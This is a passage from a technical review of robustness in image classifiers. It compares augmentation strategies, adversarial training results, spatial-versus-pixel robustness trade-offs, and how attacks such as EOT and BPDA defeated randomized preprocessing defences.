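| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
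| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

A realistic model of the change matters far more than how training chooses examples from it. Random draws and worst-of-K are never more than 2.5 points apart, and both usually beat standard training by 10 points or more. Gradient search is erratic, coming first by 14 points for brighter German signs but last of the three methods by 13 to 19 points in three other rows.

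The classifier's accuracy also depends on the quality of G's images. When Robey and colleagues used early snapshots of G, which produced little more than noise, the classifier's accuracy barely improved, but the gains grew as G got better. A good G can also work on other datasets. Training with a G that had learned brightness changes from German signs raised accuracy on darkened CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%.

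The comparison with AugMix on ImageNet photographs is less convincing. For snow, contrast and brightness, AugMix scored between 0.6% and 1.1% on a task with 50 categories, where random guessing would score 2%. Scores below chance suggest that something went wrong in training or testing. On fog, where AugMix worked, it beat the learned model by 29.1% to 24.6%.

### Why a larger K sometimes does no good

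In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports that worst-of-K training on learned variations generally did worse with K = 10 than with K = 1, and that training on five random draws at once sometimes beat both. He suggests that diverse examples often help more than the hardest ones.

The figures support this only weakly. In 17 tests on digits, house numbers and traffic signs, accuracy was higher with K = 1 than with K = 10 in ten, lower in five and equal in two. Thirteen of the differences were under one point, and the largest was 2.5 points. Training on five random draws did better than both worst-of-K versions in six tests, by up to 4.5 points, but worse than both in nine, once by 14 points. The 2020 paper reports the opposite result on SVHN images with changed brightness, where worst-of-K accuracy rose from 81.2% at K = 1 to 83.2% at K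 = 20, while accuracy with K random draws fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

The way the algorithm selects transformations may explain why K matters so little here. Engstrom and colleagues keep the worst of ten versions of each image separately. The published pseudocode of Robey and colleagues instead draws several sets of δ values, each with one value for every image in a minibatch, and keeps the set with the highest total loss. High and low losses largely cancel in that total. If the losses are independent and normally distributed, picking the worst of ten for each image raises the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while picking the worst of ten sets for a minibatch of 64, the size used in the thesis, raises it by only about 0.2. "Worst-of-10" in these experiments is then barely harder than a single random draw, so the results provide little evidence about selection for each image.

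### Accuracy, calibration and cost in 2026

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared the three ways of choosing learned variations on CURE-TSR, with K = 10 and ten gradient steps. The researchers trained a small network five times with each method and tested it at five severities of snow and rain. In the heaviest snow, accuracy was 76.1% with random draws, 76.2% with worst-of-10 and 75.8% with gradient search, compared with under 70% for standard training. In the heaviest rain, accuracy was 59.2% with random draws, 59.5% with worst-of-10 and 62.8% with gradient search, compared with 57.9% for standard training.

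The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In the heaviest snow and rain, this error exceeded 30% for standard training and was roughly 20% to 22% for all three methods that used learned variations. Networks trained with these methods were still badly overconfident, though less than those given standard training.

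Training with gradient search took the longest, followed by worst-of-10 and then random draws. Two hybrids, which started the gradient search from a random draw or from the worst of ten, gave no consistent improvement despite the longer training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore recommend random draws as an efficient compromise. The snow results support this well, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between gradient search and random draws is only −1.3 to 1.9 points. For rain, however, the best gradient-trained network reached 70.2% accuracy and the best one trained on random draws reached 66.1%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

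Both of those networks had trained on mild variations, at severity 2 of 5. Networks trained on the most severe rain did worse in that rain than those trained on the milder range. When variations were chosen at random, using the milder range added 7 points without extra computation, more than the 4 points added by gradient search. Milder training may work better because the generator renders heavy rain less faithfully than light rain, though the study didn't test this.

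AugMix again did badly, with 29.7% in the heaviest rain. But Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it with an ordinary classification loss instead of its consistency penalty. A penalty greatly improved the results of random draws in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so this experiment tests AugMix's images, not the full method.

### When to train on hard examples and when on varied ones

Studies disagree over hard examples partly because they use different tests. Rotation studies mostly report worst-case accuracy, while the weather studies report average accuracy on a fixed set of corrupted pictures. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, worst-of-10 training beats random training by 10.3 points on the worst case in the grid, but by only 1.4 points on a single random draw. Small differences between random and worst-of-K training are therefore to be expected in the weather studies,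 even if selecting hard examples works as intended.

Training on hard examples is most useful against an attacker who can search a small, known set of transformations. The network must then classify each image correctly under every setting, and random training rarely includes the few settings that still cause errors. About ten draws per image, with a consistency penalty, capture most of the available gain. If that takes too much compute, applying the penalty to a single random draw per image is the better choice, because on CIFAR-10 the penalty helped slightly more than the other nine draws.

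Variety in the training images matters more when the conditions the classifier will face are unknown or the transformation model is unreliable. A search for the highest loss will favour a generator's mistakes, such as a sign smeared beyond recognition, because those images are hard for any classifier. Selecting by loss also narrows the range of examples, as Cho and Chunara showed for weighted selection.

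Cho and Chunara argue that randomly drawn augmentations can conflict, so that learning from one distorts features the network learned from another. For instance, training on greyscale copies teaches a network to ignore colour, but in a heavily blurred copy colour may be the best remaining clue. They compare the effect to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and they improve random augmentation by countering this forgetting instead of searching for harder images.

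## Whether transformed training images protect against pixel perturbations

Training on rotated, blurred or recoloured images makes a network more reliable on such images, but gives it almost no protection against pixel-bounded perturbations of the usual test size, ε = 8/255. Within adversarial training, well-chosen augmentation can add two or three percentage points of robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under a pixel-bounded attack). There is also evidence that robustness to pixel perturbations can conflict with robustness to rotations and shifts.

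### Augmentation without adversarial training

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, trained networks with five augmentation schemes and attacked them with PGD. Besides AugMix and DeepAugment, they used RandAugment, which applies random sequences of simple operations, PixMix, which blends each image with other pictures, and StyleAug, which redraws images in varied styles. The attacks were bounded in either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance, the latter being the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, so lower is better.

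| Training images | CIFAR-10, blur, noise and weather | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack | ImageNet, ℓ∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 30.5 | 98.5 | 77.7 | 99.7 |
| AugMix | 15.2 | 99.6 | 70.7 | 99.7 |
| RandAugment | 19.7 | 99.9 | 76.3 | 99.7 |
| PixMix | 10.6 | 99.5 | 65.2 | 99.6 |
| DeepAugment | 31.9 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 99.6 |
| StyleAug | 30.5 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 99.9 |

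AugMix halves the errors on corrupted images but does not protect against the ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training has the lowest ℓ∞ error of the six training methods, though the error is too high for any of them to be usable. The ℓ2 results are more mixed. PixMix cuts the error by 12 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it from 57.9% to 63.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Yoo and Yoon's theory predicts better results than these. They prove, under some assumptions, that an augmentation leads to flatter minima if it sometimes produces images very close to the original. At flatter minima, small changes to the network's parameters barely raise the loss, and they prove that this improves a bound on the error under changed conditions. They say their experiments confirm the theory. That seems fair for corrupted images, but the ℓ∞ results don't support it, and closeness to the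 original doesn't predict the ℓ2 ranking either. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix's images lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 0.1% of PixMix's, yet PixMix had the lower error under the ℓ2 attack (90.1% against 92.8%).

### Which augmentations help against very small perturbations

An attack that fools every network can't show whether one is slightly better than another. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore based their main comparison on a much weaker attack, with ε = 1/255. They studied five newer augmentations:

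- MixUp averages two images and their labels.
- Manifold MixUp does the same to the network's internal features.
- Cutout blanks out a square.
- CutMix fills the square with part of another image.
- The fifth method replaces images with artificial ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

Earlier papers had nearly always tested such methods on top of classical augmentation, so it was unclear which part produced the robustness. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested each method alone and then with a classical set of random crops, mirror flips, rotations, and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation. They also varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100% in ten steps. They trained a ResNet-18 three times for each setting, on CIFAR-10 and, except for the artificial images, on CIFAR-100. They then attacked each test image with 100 steps of PGD.

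Used alone, MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix made the networks clearly easier to fool than no augmentation did, and the effect grew with the share of augmented images. Cutout reduced robustness slightly, and the artificial images made little difference. The classical bundle greatly reduced the attack's success, and adding it to any of the newer methods also made a network more robust than one trained without augmentation.

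Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation. But their summary rates the classical bundle alone at least as highly as every combination, which suggests that the newer methods may have contributed nothing. The study did not test the rotations separately from the crops, flips and colour changes, so it is unknown which part of the bundle improves robustness.

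The benefit is also limited to tiny perturbations. On CIFAR-10, even the best networks misclassified more than half of the images at ε = 1/255, more than 85% at 2/255 and more than 97% at 4/255. At 8/255, every network misclassified more than 99.7%. PGD can miss some adversarial examples, so the true failure rates are at least this high.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues added small random perturbations to test images and counted how often the prediction changed, which helps to explain why random augmentation gives so little protection. On CIFAR-10, at most about 1% of these perturbations changed the prediction, although the same networks misclassified most images perturbed by PGD. Damaging directions are so rare in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images that random variation almost never includes them, and a network can train on millions of random variants that contain none.

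They also looked into why some augmentations do harm. Earlier research had built a set of images from "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. About 53% of MixUp images and 54% of CutMix images had their nearest neighbour in that set, compared with 13% for the classical bundle. The pattern is suggestive but imperfect, because artificial images were closer to the non-robust set than Cutout images were (39% against 28%) yet produced slightly more robust networks.

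### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training protects against pixel-bounded attacks, but it is prone to robust overfitting. Late in training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. Clean accuracy improves on both sets during this period, so monitoring it alone does not reveal the problem.

On CIFAR-10, the decline typically starts soon after the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, drops to a tenth of its value. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on a separate set of attacked images. More data also works. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues eliminated the decline by adding 500,000 images.

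Three groups tried augmentation in 2020 and reported no benefit, although it is an easy substitute for extra data and would be expected to help too. Rice, Wong and Kolter, for example, found that Cutout and MixUp slowed the decline in robust accuracy but neither beat early stopping alone.

Those early failures concerned only what further augmentation could add, because the baseline already included some. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally pads each image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32-pixel square, which shifts the image by up to four pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues found that, at ε = 8/255, these random crops raised robust accuracy by about 11 points, from 42.3% without any augmentation to 53.7%.

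### Weight averaging and the reversal

Rebuffi and colleagues got a further gain by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Alongside the network's parameters θ, the training program keeps a second set θ′ and updates it after every step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.999, θ′ is roughly an average over the last 1,000 steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the paper's batch size. The averaged network then classifies the images. The next table gives robust accuracy under a combination of strong gradient attacks at ε = 8/255. Both columns use weight averaging. The Wide ResNets are larger than the ResNet-18, and the 70-layer one is the largest.

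| Dataset and network | Random crops (%) | CutMix (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 56.8 | 57.3 |

Clean accuracy also rose for the Wide ResNets, by 1.8 points for the 28-layer network on CIFAR-10. It fell by 2.6 points for the small ResNet-18, which may lack the capacity for harder images. The gain on SVHN was tiny because its photographs often contain several digits, so pasting in part of another image makes it unclear which digit the label refers to.

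The gain requires both CutMix and weight averaging. Without averaging, the 28-layer network scored about 52.5% with CutMix, slightly worse than the 53.7% with random crops. Averaging added 5 points to the CutMix network's score and less than 1 point to the random-crop network's. This reconciles the 2021 result with the earlier ones, since a researcher who tried CutMix without averaging would have seen no benefit.

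Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging the parameters acts like a vote among snapshots of the network. A vote helps if the snapshots are about equally good but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had robust accuracies of 53.2%, 53.1% and 52.9%, but on 10,000 images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With random crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including them makes the averaged network worse. The best τ for random crops was therefore 0.9925, which averages over a much shorter period of about 130 steps, while CutMix kept improving as τ rose to 0.999.

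CutMix's success doesn't carry over directly to rotation or recolouring, because CutMix is neither an affine transformation nor a colour change. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy, as did posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. MixUp, which blends whole images, gained only 0.9 points over random crops. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentation for adversarial training must preserve fine local detail, which cutting and pasting leaves intact within each piece. This fits their results, although they didn't test it in isolation.

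### Hardness, diversity and learned policies

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, showed that augmentation can also help without weight averaging. They distinguished an augmentation's hardness, which is how much it lowers the accuracy of a network that hasn't trained on it, from its diversity, which is how varied its outputs are. More diversity generally improved both clean and robust accuracy. More hardness raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy somewhat, until a point beyond which both fell. Earlier attempts could therefore have failed because the augmentation was too mild to stop the overfitting or so harsh that the network couldn't fit the data.

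Their scheme begins with Cropshift, which crops a random region of the image and places it at a random position in the frame. The usual padded crop leaves empty strips along the border in only a few arrangements, so Cropshift gives more variety for a similar loss of content. The full scheme adds colour and shape changes and random erasing, with strengths tuned to balance hardness. Weight averaging improved the results further.

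One fixed strength can't suit every image, since a rotation that barely affects a large, centred aeroplane may push half of a small bird out of the frame. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, published online in 2024) trains a second network to choose the augmentation for each image during adversarial training. This network is rewarded for making images easy to attack, keeping them close to the original data and varying its choices. Without the reward for closeness, it would favour badly damaged images. In the researchers' tests on several datasets and architectures, AROID did better than the fixed schemes, including Li and Spratling's own.

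### A controlled comparison in 2026

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) give a more sceptical picture in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained networks with seven kinds of adversarial training and four augmentation schemes, three times each, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. Two of the schemes, AutoAugment and AugMix, include rotations, shears and colour changes, so this comparison is closer to affine and colour augmentation than the CutMix experiments. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet trained with six of the methods. "Weight perturbation" means training also nudges the network's parameters in the most harmful direction. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are later methods related to TRADES.

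| Training method | Basic | Cutout | AutoAugment | AugMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training | 51.6 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Plain, with weight perturbation | 53.6 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| TRADES | 52.9 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 55.9 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 49.9 |

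The choice of training method matters more than the choice of augmentation. Apart from the two TRADES results with AugMix, scores vary by less than two points within each row, but by almost six within the Basic column. The low TRADES score with AugMix has a standard deviation of 7.8 points over three runs, so at least one run probably went badly wrong, and the score is not a reliable measure of AugMix's typical effect.

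The published training settings don't list weight averaging, so these small differences are what one would expect from the work of Rebuffi and colleagues. They don't contradict the gains from augmentation with averaging. Also, no one tuned these schemes for adversarial training, whereas Li and Spratling did tune theirs.

Augmentation mattered more in some other settings. Sournac and colleagues propose a seventh method, EV-AT, which trains the network to keep its confidence stable under attack. On CIFAR-100, EV-AT's robust accuracy was 27.8% with basic augmentation, 30.7% with Cutout and 30.4% with AutoAugment, which also raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points. But on a small 18-layer network, replacing basic augmentation with AutoAugment lowered the CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of TRADES with weight perturbation from 51.3% to 48.5%. That loss is consistent with Li and Spratling's limit on hardness,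 which a small network would reach sooner.

### What pixel training does to spatial robustness

Pixel-bounded adversarial training also fails to make classifiers robust to rotations and shifts. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, it left grid accuracy at only 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and reduced it to 1.2% on MNIST.

| Network | Clean | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
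| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 |

On MNIST, pixel training left robustness to rotations unchanged but severely reduced robustness to shifts. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained network scored lower than the standard network on both, mainly because it was less accurate to begin with. It kept 74% of its clean accuracy under shifts and 26% under rotations, while the standard network kept 71% and 27%. The CIFAR-10 networks used random crops and the MNIST network didn't, which might be why shifts did much more harm on MNIST.

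### Attacks that combine both

An attacker can combine the two kinds of change. In 2017, Tramèr and Boneh described to Engstrom and colleagues an attack that rotates an image slightly, flips a few random pixels and then adds a pixel-bounded perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues measured the combined effect more systematically by running PGD on its own, with random rotations and shifts, and with the full grid, each at a range of ε values.

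The losses of accuracy roughly added up until accuracy reached zero. If a pixel perturbation alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 points and a rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50. If the attacks succeeded independently and did not interact, the combined loss would be only 44 points, because both would succeed on the same 6% of images. Additive losses mean either that the attacks succeed on mostly different images or that together they cause errors on some images where neither would succeed alone. The composite colour attack produced many errors of the second kind.

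Because the losses in accuracy add up, a defender who tests each attack separately can miss poor accuracy under both together. A network with 90% accuracy without an attack, and 60% under either pixel perturbations or rotations, might have only 30% under both.

### Why the two goals might conflict

Engstrom and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as largely orthogonal, so training for one leaves the other mostly unchanged. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that the two conflict in some settings. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the idea.

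Suppose an image belongs to class +1 or class −1. One number in it, at a fixed position, equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 10,000 numbers are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.02 times the class. A classifier could use either kind of evidence:

- **The single strong number.** Its accuracy is 95%, and a pixel perturbation of 0.04 can't change the sign of a number equal to 1 or −1. But a small shift moves the strong number away and puts noise in its place, which cuts accuracy to about 51%.
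- **The sum of the weak numbers.** The sum averages 200 times the class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. A shift only rearranges the numbers and leaves the sum almost the same. But an attacker who moves every number by 0.04 against the class turns the average from 200 to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

A classifier must rely on the strong number to resist pixel perturbations and on the weak ones to resist shifts. The collapse of the pixel-trained MNIST network under shifts looks like the first case, but that doesn't prove the mechanism is the same.

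The argument assumes that once the strong number has moved, nothing distinguishes it from the noise around it, so no classifier can find it. Photographs may not satisfy this assumption, since a dog's ear is recognisable wherever it appears in the picture. A network that detects strong patterns at any position could in principle resist both attacks, as people evidently do. The theorem therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but not how much of it is unavoidable in real networks.

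Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Have it All?*, also prove a trade-off between spatial and pixel robustness in a simple statistical model, and they find it in real networks. Robustness to pixel perturbations fell steadily as they trained networks on larger random rotations, and training against increasingly large pixel perturbations lowered accuracy on randomly transformed images. They measure spatial robustness by average-case accuracy, which is a much easier test than Engstrom and colleagues' grid.

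The first of these findings seems to conflict with the results of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, whose bundle of classical augmentations included rotation and improved robustness at ε = 1/255. Most likely, the bundle's crops, flips and colour changes outweighed any harm from its rotations. Kamath and colleagues varied only the angle, which is the better test of what rotation does. Adding the bundle's components one at a time would show whether the other changes outweighed the effect of rotation.

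### Training for both at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training one network against several attacks. One trains on whichever attack gives the highest loss for each image, and the other trains on all of them and averages the losses. Both produced networks that resisted every attack to some degree, but none matched the networks trained against one attack alone. They also tested an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Training on each attack separately doesn't cover such mixtures.

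Composite training, which does include mixtures, has a similar drawback. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy under combined changes but lowered accuracy under pixel perturbations alone.

Kamath and colleagues used a training curriculum that starts with small rotations and small pixel perturbations and increases both as training goes on. It gave better combinations of robustness to rotations and robustness to pixel perturbations than training at full strength from the start. So part of the conflict between the two comes from how networks are usually trained, and a better schedule can reduce it, but nobody has yet trained a network that is as robust to each attack as a network trained against that attack alone.

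## Random transformations applied before classification

Randomly transforming an image before classification might disrupt a pixel-bounded perturbation in two ways. Blurring and similar operations remove fine detail, which may contain much of the perturbation, and the randomness prevents the attacker from knowing exactly which image the network will receive.

A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the amplitude of a striped pattern with f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1, stripes that repeat every four pixels (f = 0.25) keep about 29% of their amplitude, so a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to about 2.3/255. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 93%. An attacker who knows about the blur can use coarser patterns. PGD finds them automatically because it can compute gradients through a fixed, smooth operation. Guo and colleagues expected median filtering to be weak for the same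 reason, and concluded that a strong defence should be both random and hard to differentiate.

If a system rotates every image by a random angle before classifying it, an attacker needs one perturbation that works for most angles. Finding one is harder than fooling the network on a single known image, but much easier than researchers assumed in the early papers.

### The early defences and their first results

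Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a black 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested the defence on ImageNet images that their networks had classified correctly before any attack. The table shows the percentage that Inception-v3 still classified correctly under three attacks. In the last column, the attacker tuned the perturbation to 21 of the combinations.

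| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker tunes to 21 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 10/255 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 62.9 |

The defence appears very effective against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but both search for a very small perturbation that changes the label. The resulting images lie just across the network's decision boundary, so a slight shift can move them back. The fast gradient sign method is much cruder, but it changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount and does far more damage to the defended network.

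Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 combinations at once "computationally impossible". Their defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, scored 0.924 and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

They also tried random colour changes, which were much less effective. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, Inception-v3 had 34.5% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack with random brightness changes, compared with 96.9% with resizing and padding. Brightness changes may work less well because they leave every part of the perturbation on the pixel it was made for.

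Guo and colleagues tested four transformations besides the random crops. The two simple ones are JPEG compression and reducing each colour value to eight levels. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. In the later experiments, they chose each replacement patch at random from the ten closest matches.

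Averaging over the random crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of attacked images when the attacker had the network but didn't know about the defence. The most one could expect was 76%. Total variation minimisation and quilting gave the right label for 30% to 40%. Training the network on transformed images made the defences much more effective, with quilting stopping 80% to 90% of attacks made for an ordinary network. When the attacker had the retrained network but not the transformation, the best defences classified up to half of the images correctly.

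### Averaging over the randomness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked both defences with full knowledge of how they worked, though without knowing the random draws in advance. They used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which draws m random transformations t₁ to t_m at every step and averages their gradients:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign( average over j of ∇L(h(t_j(x_old)), y) ) )

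Here h is the classifier, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary PGD. The method works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Suppose that, for one pixel value, five draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2, 2 and −1. Their average is 1, so the attack raises the value. An attacker who used only one of these draws would lower it two times in five.

EOT needs a gradient through each transformation, but some transformations have no useful gradient. For example, reducing colours to eight levels turns both 0.60 and 0.61 into 0.57, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real transformation when computing the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged. This is often good enough because the defence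 has to keep the image looking much the same. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute for the output as well worked far less well or not at all.

EOT reduced the accuracy of Xie's defence to 0% with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. They used EOT to break Guo's crops, BPDA to break JPEG compression and colour reduction, and both to break total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest of these defences had 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered.

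Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, including these two. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for designs that deny the attacker a usable gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

### A barrage of transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, later combined many more transformations, each known to be a weak defence on its own. Their system, BaRT, applies a random selection from 25 transformations in random order, with random settings. These include blurs, colour shifts, added noise, JPEG compression and zooming.

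Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work, even after allowing for obfuscated gradients. According to NVIDIA's summary, the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels for 57.1% of attacked images (top-5 accuracy). That implies about 2.4% for the earlier work, so the ratio is large partly because the earlier accuracy was so low.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They attacked it using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and ε = 16/255. Accuracy was 88.1% without an attack. The original evaluation had used BPDA with small neural networks that imitated each transformation, and an attack of that kind reduced accuracy to 52.3%. An attack that treated the transformations as if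 they did nothing reduced it to 36.5%, and one that used exact gradients wherever they existed, and the imitating networks only for the rest, reduced it to 25.2%.

Using the imitations was therefore worse than using none. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitating network depended only on input pixels up to about 11 pixels away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves content much further across a 224-pixel image. The imitating networks had also trained on untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered.

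### Noisy gradients

BaRT's settings had no particular justification, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence they could. They used 33 transformations with usable gradients and searched automatically for how often and how strongly to apply each. The defence averages the network's probabilities over several transformed copies of an image. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette.

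| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Standard EOT | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

On Imagenette, testing with only standard expectation over transformation (EOT) would have made the defended classifier look like one of the most robust in the literature. The difference between this result and that of a stronger attack comes from the variance of the gradient, meaning how much it changes from one random draw to the next.

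Suppose the loss gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across random transformations. The average over ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the correct sign only 62% of the time. With 100 draws, the sign is correct 84% of the time. If the standard deviation of single draws is halved, ten draws give the correct sign 74% of the time. For well-behaved problems, the theoretical error after T steps is roughly 1/T + s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Once the second term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps.

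Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the variance in two ways and then chose an optimiser that tolerates what is left:

- **A different loss.** Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the results. When the network is very confident in the right answer, that draw contributes almost no gradient, so a few draws can dominate the average. The new attack averages the network's raw scores first. It then maximises the highest wrong score minus the correct one.
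- **More weight on shortcuts.** The network has connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The attack halves the gradient that comes through the layers themselves, because the gradients through the shortcuts agree better between draws.
- **Momentum.** Each step combines several running totals of past gradients, so noise from single steps partly cancels out.

All three parts of the attack mattered. It reduced accuracy on Imagenette only to 51% without momentum, and to 23% with momentum but the old loss. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

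High variance can also explain a result that BaRT's developers took as evidence for their defence. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between successive PGD steps, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It fell from 0.28 without transformations to 0.016 with ten, and they concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many transformations. But noisy estimates of a good direction would also be nearly perpendicular to each other, and 0.016 is still about eight times the average for random directions in 150,528 dimensions.

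Slow attacks make adversarial training difficult as well. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their defence against 50 steps of their own attack. This raised accuracy under attack from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. Ordinary adversarial training, with no random transformations, reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

### Defences that fall without EOT

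In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues examined whether expectation over transformation (EOT) had been necessary to break the early defences. They repeated earlier successful attacks on five random defences with only one random draw per step, using more steps or smaller ones where necessary. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against Xie's defence, the attack succeeded on every image after 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Against Guo's, it succeeded on 99.0% of images after 1,000.

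They also tried a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Fifty steps of plain PGD at ε = 8/255 fooled the network on every ImageNet picture it had classified correctly.

This is consistent with the finding by Sitawarin and colleagues that even EOT was too weak. PGD with small steps changes the image only slightly between draws, so over many steps it averages the randomness much as EOT does within each step. That is enough when the gradients through different draws mostly point the same way. With more randomness, averaging several draws at each step helps. Gao and colleagues tested this against heavy Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1), using 1,000 gradient computations per image in attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. Ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared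 with 34.8% for one draw at each of 1,000 steps.

### Robustness against consistency

More randomness also lowers accuracy, because a network that was not trained on heavily transformed images classifies them badly. Defenders usually train the network on such images until it assigns the same class with and without the transformation. But if the transformation never changes the network's classification, it cannot change the result of an attack either. Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and invariance, and prove it for a simple model.

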